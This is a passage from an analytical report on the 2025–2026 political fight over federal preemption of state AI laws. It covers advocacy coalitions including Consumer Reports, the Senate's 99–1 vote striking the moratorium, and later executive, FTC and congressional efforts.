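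The groups' last argument was about the shorter term of five years, which they feared might have reassured some senators. They warned that temporary federal bans easily become permanent, but gave no example. One example is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which the Consumer Technology Association had cited in favor of the moratorium. Congress passed it in 1998 for three years, kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016. This is only one case, but it shows that an expiry date can be weak protection when an industry benefits from renewal.

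### Who signed

Child safety and anti-trafficking groups made up much of the list. Unions that signed included the AFT, which represents teachers, and the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers. The NAACP, the American Association of People with Disabilities, Greenpeace USA and several musicians' organizations also signed. Consumer Reports signed alongside other consumer groups, including the Consumer Federation of America and the National Consumers League.

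The same list included the Center for Arizona Policy, a Christian conservative group that opposes abortion; the socially conservative Center for Family and Human Rights; and the newsletter Dear Christian Parent. These signatories agree with Greenpeace on little else. Their signatures made it hard to dismiss opposition to the moratorium as a liberal cause, which mattered because Republicans held the Senate majority.

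The number of signatories is only a rough guide to the coalition's strength, because the "over 130 organizations" included a public library in Pennsylvania and individuals such as the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah. At least one signatory, the Social Media Victims Law Center, had a direct interest in the outcome. It sues social media companies on behalf of families, and the moratorium might have given those companies a new defense.

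### The letters without Consumer Reports

Other coalitions wrote similar letters. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, sent *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) to members of Congress on 19 May and another letter to the Senate on 25 June. Neither lists Consumer Reports as a signatory.

The Demand Progress coalition leaned further left, with more unions and civil rights groups and none of the Christian conservatives. Its members also took a harder line, telling the Senate that no version of the moratorium was acceptable and calling the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail". They described the provision as "total immunity" for AI companies, which ignored the exemption for generally applicable laws. But they had a good reason to doubt that the exemption would help much. Without transparency rules, they argued, regulators might not learn enough about an AI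 system to enforce ordinary laws against discrimination or negligence.

A third coalition wrote mainly about children. Common Sense Media (2025) announced its first letter, from 77 groups, on 21 May. It named the four leaders but not the other signatories, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Consumer Reports signed. The same leaders sent an expanded letter in late June with more than 140 groups, and Consumer Reports was not among them. According to Encode AI (2025), Blackburn shared that letter on 28 June and wrote of the signatories, "We must stand with them." She reached her deal with Cruz the next day.

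### State officials

Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress on 16 May, before any of these coalitions did. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*, a Reuters report, named Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia among them. Tennessee and Utah each had an AI law at risk. The attorneys general called it "irresponsible" to stop the states from acting while Congress failed to act. Their opposition mattered because they enforce consumer law, though they were also defending their own powers.

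On 3 June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states sent their own letter, led by Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reported that they pointed to the long absence of federal action on privacy and social media, and feared that states would have to wait just as long for AI rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted the National Conference of State Legislatures, which called the provision "a clear overreach". The lawmakers' letter was linked to the petition campaign through Common Sense Media and ARI, which helped organize it.

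## The 99–1 vote and what it settled

On the afternoon of 30 June 2025, the moratorium looked likely to survive. Blackburn and Cruz had agreed on their five-year version the day before, and Republicans "appeared closer to retaining" the moratorium, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025). The Senate had begun its "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before final passage of a reconciliation bill. Before dawn the next morning, 99 senators voted to remove the moratorium.

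### The collapse of the Blackburn-Cruz deal

The compromise angered people in both parties. On the left, critics included unions, consumer groups and the coalition whose letter Consumer Reports had signed. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, reported that Blackburn also heard from unhappy allies on the right. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said on his podcast that he had called her about striking the moratorium, which he saw as a threat to states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator from Texas, Cruz's state, and Mike Davis, founder of the conservative Article III Project, also fought the moratorium.

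Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment on 30 June to strip out the whole provision. That night Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz and joined them. Their amendment, No. 2814, proposed striking section 40012. Its four sponsors were Blackburn, Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The Congressional Record lists three other senators as cosponsors, including Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican.

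Blackburn told the Senate there were "problems with the language" of the compromise. She said the states had acted while Congress had failed to pass an online privacy law or the NO FAKES Act. In a statement to Wired that Perrigo and Chow quoted, she said she feared the provision would let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress could not block the states until it passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy.

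Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025), just after the Senate had agreed to take up his compromise first and Blackburn's amendment second. He complained that the compromise "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out a couple of hours earlier (Congressional Record, 2025). But he withdrew it without a vote, said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote.

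A voice vote leaves no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call, which ran from 4:09 to 4:24. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists it as Vote No. 363, with 99 in favor and 1 against.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He did not speak in the short debate. A person familiar with the matter told Perrigo and Chow that his vote may have been a mistake. He opposed the budget bill as a whole, so he was not simply defending the party's text.

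### What the margin measured

Cruz withdrew the five-year compromise before senators could vote on it, so they could either strike the section or leave the earlier, ten-year version in the bill. He had also conceded before the roll call began, so a senator who favored the moratorium could no longer save it. Voting to keep it would only have put that senator on record against most Republican governors and, if the polls were right, most voters. Cruz voted to strike it. He didn't explain his vote on the floor, but his request for a voice vote suggests he wanted to spare his colleagues a pointless and awkward choice.

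A contested vote would probably have been much closer. CalMatters (2025) reported that Democrats were united against the moratorium, which gave its opponents 47 votes. Amendments fail on a tie, as three did that night, so the opponents needed four Republicans. Blackburn, Collins and Murkowski backed the amendment, and Perrigo and Chow named Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky as opponents of the moratorium. Those five bring the total to 52. A few other Republicans may have shared their doubts, but very probably not all of the remaining 48.

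The same count casts some doubt on Cruz's claim about the compromise. Even with Blackburn's support, the compromise would have failed by 51 votes to 49 if the Democrats and the other four Republicans had all opposed it. Cruz could still have been right, because some of the four might have accepted a milder version. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, also thought that hours earlier "it looked like the moratorium might have survived" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

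The vote is also weak evidence of how senators view preemption in general. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the result partly because it would let Congress work on "a new federal framework". Blackburn said she was waiting for a preemptive federal law. Both objected to suspending state rules while Congress offered nothing in their place. A senator could agree with them and later vote for a national standard that overrode state law.

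### Why the moratorium lost

The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". But a few Republicans could decide what stayed in the budget bill because the vote was so close. It passed later that day by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Blackburn, one of those Republicans, changed her position twice in two days.

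Republican state officials help explain why the party was divided. Cantwell counted 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. Their leader, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had been Trump's press secretary, so Republicans could hardly dismiss her as an enemy of the president. Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* listed her as an opponent while Cruz was still rewriting the earlier text. But because she and the 40 attorneys general had declared their opposition before Blackburn made the deal, and it did not stop Blackburn then, it can't by itself explain why Blackburn later left the deal.

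The music industry matters to Blackburn because it is centered in Nashville. Its interest in the ELVIS Act helps explain why she fought the original moratorium and demanded exemptions. That interest explains her withdrawal only if she came to doubt that those exemptions would work.

That doubt was the point of the coalition's letter of 30 June. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credited advocacy groups with seizing on the loophole in the new text, after which Blackburn backed out. The timing and her complaint about the language fit that account. But the calls from Bannon and other conservatives came at about the same time, and her mention of "conservatives" in the statement to Wired suggests that they mattered too. Brown and O'Brien reported that parents whose children had died after online harms had also written to Congress the previous week. One of them, Megan Garcia,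 was suing the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

Axios also thought that tying the moratorium to broadband money had "backfired", because groups could warn states that they might lose their share of the full $42 billion. This warning probably hurt the moratorium more before the deal than after it, because the compromise imposed the pause only on states that took some of the new $500 million. A state that took the money and then enforced its AI laws could still have lost older grants, but it could have avoided that risk by declining the new money. Cantwell kept warning about the full fund, so the fear may have persisted after the compromise removed some of the wording that caused it.

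Public opinion seems to have been a weaker influence. The polls and petitions had not prevented the deal, but they gave senators a reason not to defend the moratorium once it was losing.

There is little evidence of Consumer Reports' own influence. In describing the backlash that preceded Blackburn's withdrawal, Perrigo and Chow quoted an open letter of 30 June that Consumer Reports had signed. They gave the number of signatories as 140, which matches an earlier letter that Consumer Reports did not sign, but the sentence they quoted comes from the 30 June letter. Consumer Reports was one of more than 130 signatories to that letter and did not lead the effort. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the letter's leaders, made the same argument under its own name the same day.

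Cruz blamed the collapse on "outside interests," including Randi Weingarten, whose teachers' union, the AFT, had signed the letter. He also blamed Communist China and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. Brown and O'Brien pointed out that he left out the Republican governors and attorneys general who had opposed him. His list served to discredit the opposition in Republicans' eyes and is poor evidence of what changed Blackburn's mind.

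None of these reporters mentioned Consumer Reports, but its May statement reached at least one state legislator, who quoted Gedye in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. The coalition probably helped defeat the compromise, but no evidence distinguishes Consumer Reports' contribution from its allies'.

### Consumer Reports after the vote

Consumer Reports welcomed the result the same morning. Gedye said Congress should not stop states from protecting their residents, "especially without offering any alternative protections". She wanted future federal law to "complement existing laws" and draw on lessons from the states.

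A federal law could do that by setting minimum protections that states could add to, but not by replacing strong state rules with weak national ones. Gedye's "especially" leaves open whether the group would accept some preemption in return for strong federal protections. Brookman had been willing to consider that trade in the NO FAKES Act.

Later in July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which proposed withholding federal AI-related funding from states with "burdensome" AI laws. Gedye objected that this left the states "in a lurch", because it was unclear which laws counted as burdensome and which funds were at risk. Such vagueness can deter lawmakers even without a formal ban, since a legislature considering a chatbot disclosure rule would have to guess whether passing it would cost the state money.

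The plan also called for a review of FTC investigations and orders to make sure they did not "burden AI innovation". Consumer Reports feared this would free developers to release harmful products. It cited the FTC's case against Rytr, which sold a tool for generating unlimited product reviews. Rytr knew some customers were producing hundreds of reviews for the same product but kept selling the tool. The FTC brought the case under its ordinary powers over unfair business practices. Supporters of the moratorium had argued that such powers made AI-specific state laws unnecessary, so weakening the FTC's use of them would undercut that argument.

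In the same statement, Gedye described a "rare and welcome consensus" that states should be allowed to keep making AI rules that protect consumers. That description overstates what the roll call showed, because the vote followed a concession. The next attempt to pass a moratorium was a better test of Republican opinion.

### The 2025 defense bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were looking for a way to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense bill to which members of Congress often attach unrelated measures. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). He wanted "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, either in the defense bill or in a separate one.

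Opponents immediately cited the July vote. Senator Markey's office (2025) released a letter urging Democrats to oppose a provision that the Senate had "overwhelmingly defeated". Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) called the same vote historic. Common Sense Media, Encode AI and Public Citizen signed the Demand Progress letter, but Consumer Reports did not. According to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back Again Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general also wrote to Congress. Forty had done so in May.

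On 2 December Scalise said that the measure would not go into the defense bill and that its supporters were "looking at other places". Belanger (2025) reported in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* that other Republicans had opposed including it. Some of them may have objected only to using the defense bill. Still, this failure is stronger evidence than the 99–1 tally that the moratorium lacked support, because the president and the House leadership wanted it and the defense bill was almost certain to pass.

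In 2026, senators tried to add another AI proposal, an antitrust exemption, to the defense bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. That proposal concerned competition law and was separate from the moratorium.

### The executive order and the FTC

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws the department considered onerous, and made states with such laws ineligible for BEAD broadband money except the funds for building networks. In July the Senate had removed a link between broadband money and state AI laws, and the order created a narrower one without a vote in Congress.

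An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) advised its clients. The order exempted child safety protections from its preemption efforts. Cruz had lost support over child safety in June.

Several of Consumer Reports' allies condemned the order. Ben Winters called it "a last-ditch effort to prop up Big Tech" in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025). Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it a betrayal of the states in his *Comment on Executive Order, “Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and, like Gedye in July, described the states as laboratories of democracy.

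On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC, the privacy group, called it "light on protection". The framework was only a recommendation, and Congress did not enact it.

The FTC tried another route to preemption on 1 July 2026, a year after the Senate vote, when it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reported that the proposal described a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under implied preemption, a court can find that federal law displaces a state law even though Congress never said so, for example because a company cannot obey both.

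According to the executive order, state laws against algorithmic discrimination could force developers to alter "truthful outputs", which could amount to deception under the FTC Act. This argument depends on the disputed assumption that a system's unaltered output is truthful. Correcting a hiring program that favors people named Jared does not make it deceptive. The argument is also weak against disclosure rules, because telling a customer that she is talking to a chatbot does not make anything less truthful.

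EPIC told the FTC that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and a court can disagree. Colorado replaced its law before a court could rule on the Justice Department's related arguments.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

The most serious effort in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, who had helped draft the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, who had opposed it. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two Republican and two Democratic colleagues.

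Their draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft exempted laws on the use or deployment of AI, so a state could still have required the shop to disclose its chatbot and regulated landlords who screen tenants with software.

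Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could have enforced some of the federal standards.

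The exchange did less for the consumer protections Consumer Reports had championed. A plan for preventing catastrophes would not help someone find out whether a recording of a relative's voice was fake. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would override the rule in California's SB 942 on embedding hidden markers in AI-generated content. Consumer Reports had cited that law throughout its campaign.

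Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a partner in the 2025 petition, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the later bill from Obernolte and Trahan, is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, third-party audits, and incident reporting. It preserves generally applicable laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. SB 942's marking rule would probably survive because it does not fit easily into any of the three areas.

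On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. Under her proposal, the federal bill would override only less protective state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Gedye had asked for something similar in July 2025, a federal law that adds to state protections without weakening them. The prospects for Trahan's proposal improved when Democrats won the House, which they will control from January 2027.

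Under a federal floor, someone would still have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law required developers to report a wide range of incidents within three days, and a state required reports within one day but only when someone had died. The state's rule would be faster but narrower, so a developer could argue in court that it was weaker and therefore void, much as companies could have argued over "undue or disproportionate burden" in the Blackburn-Cruz text.
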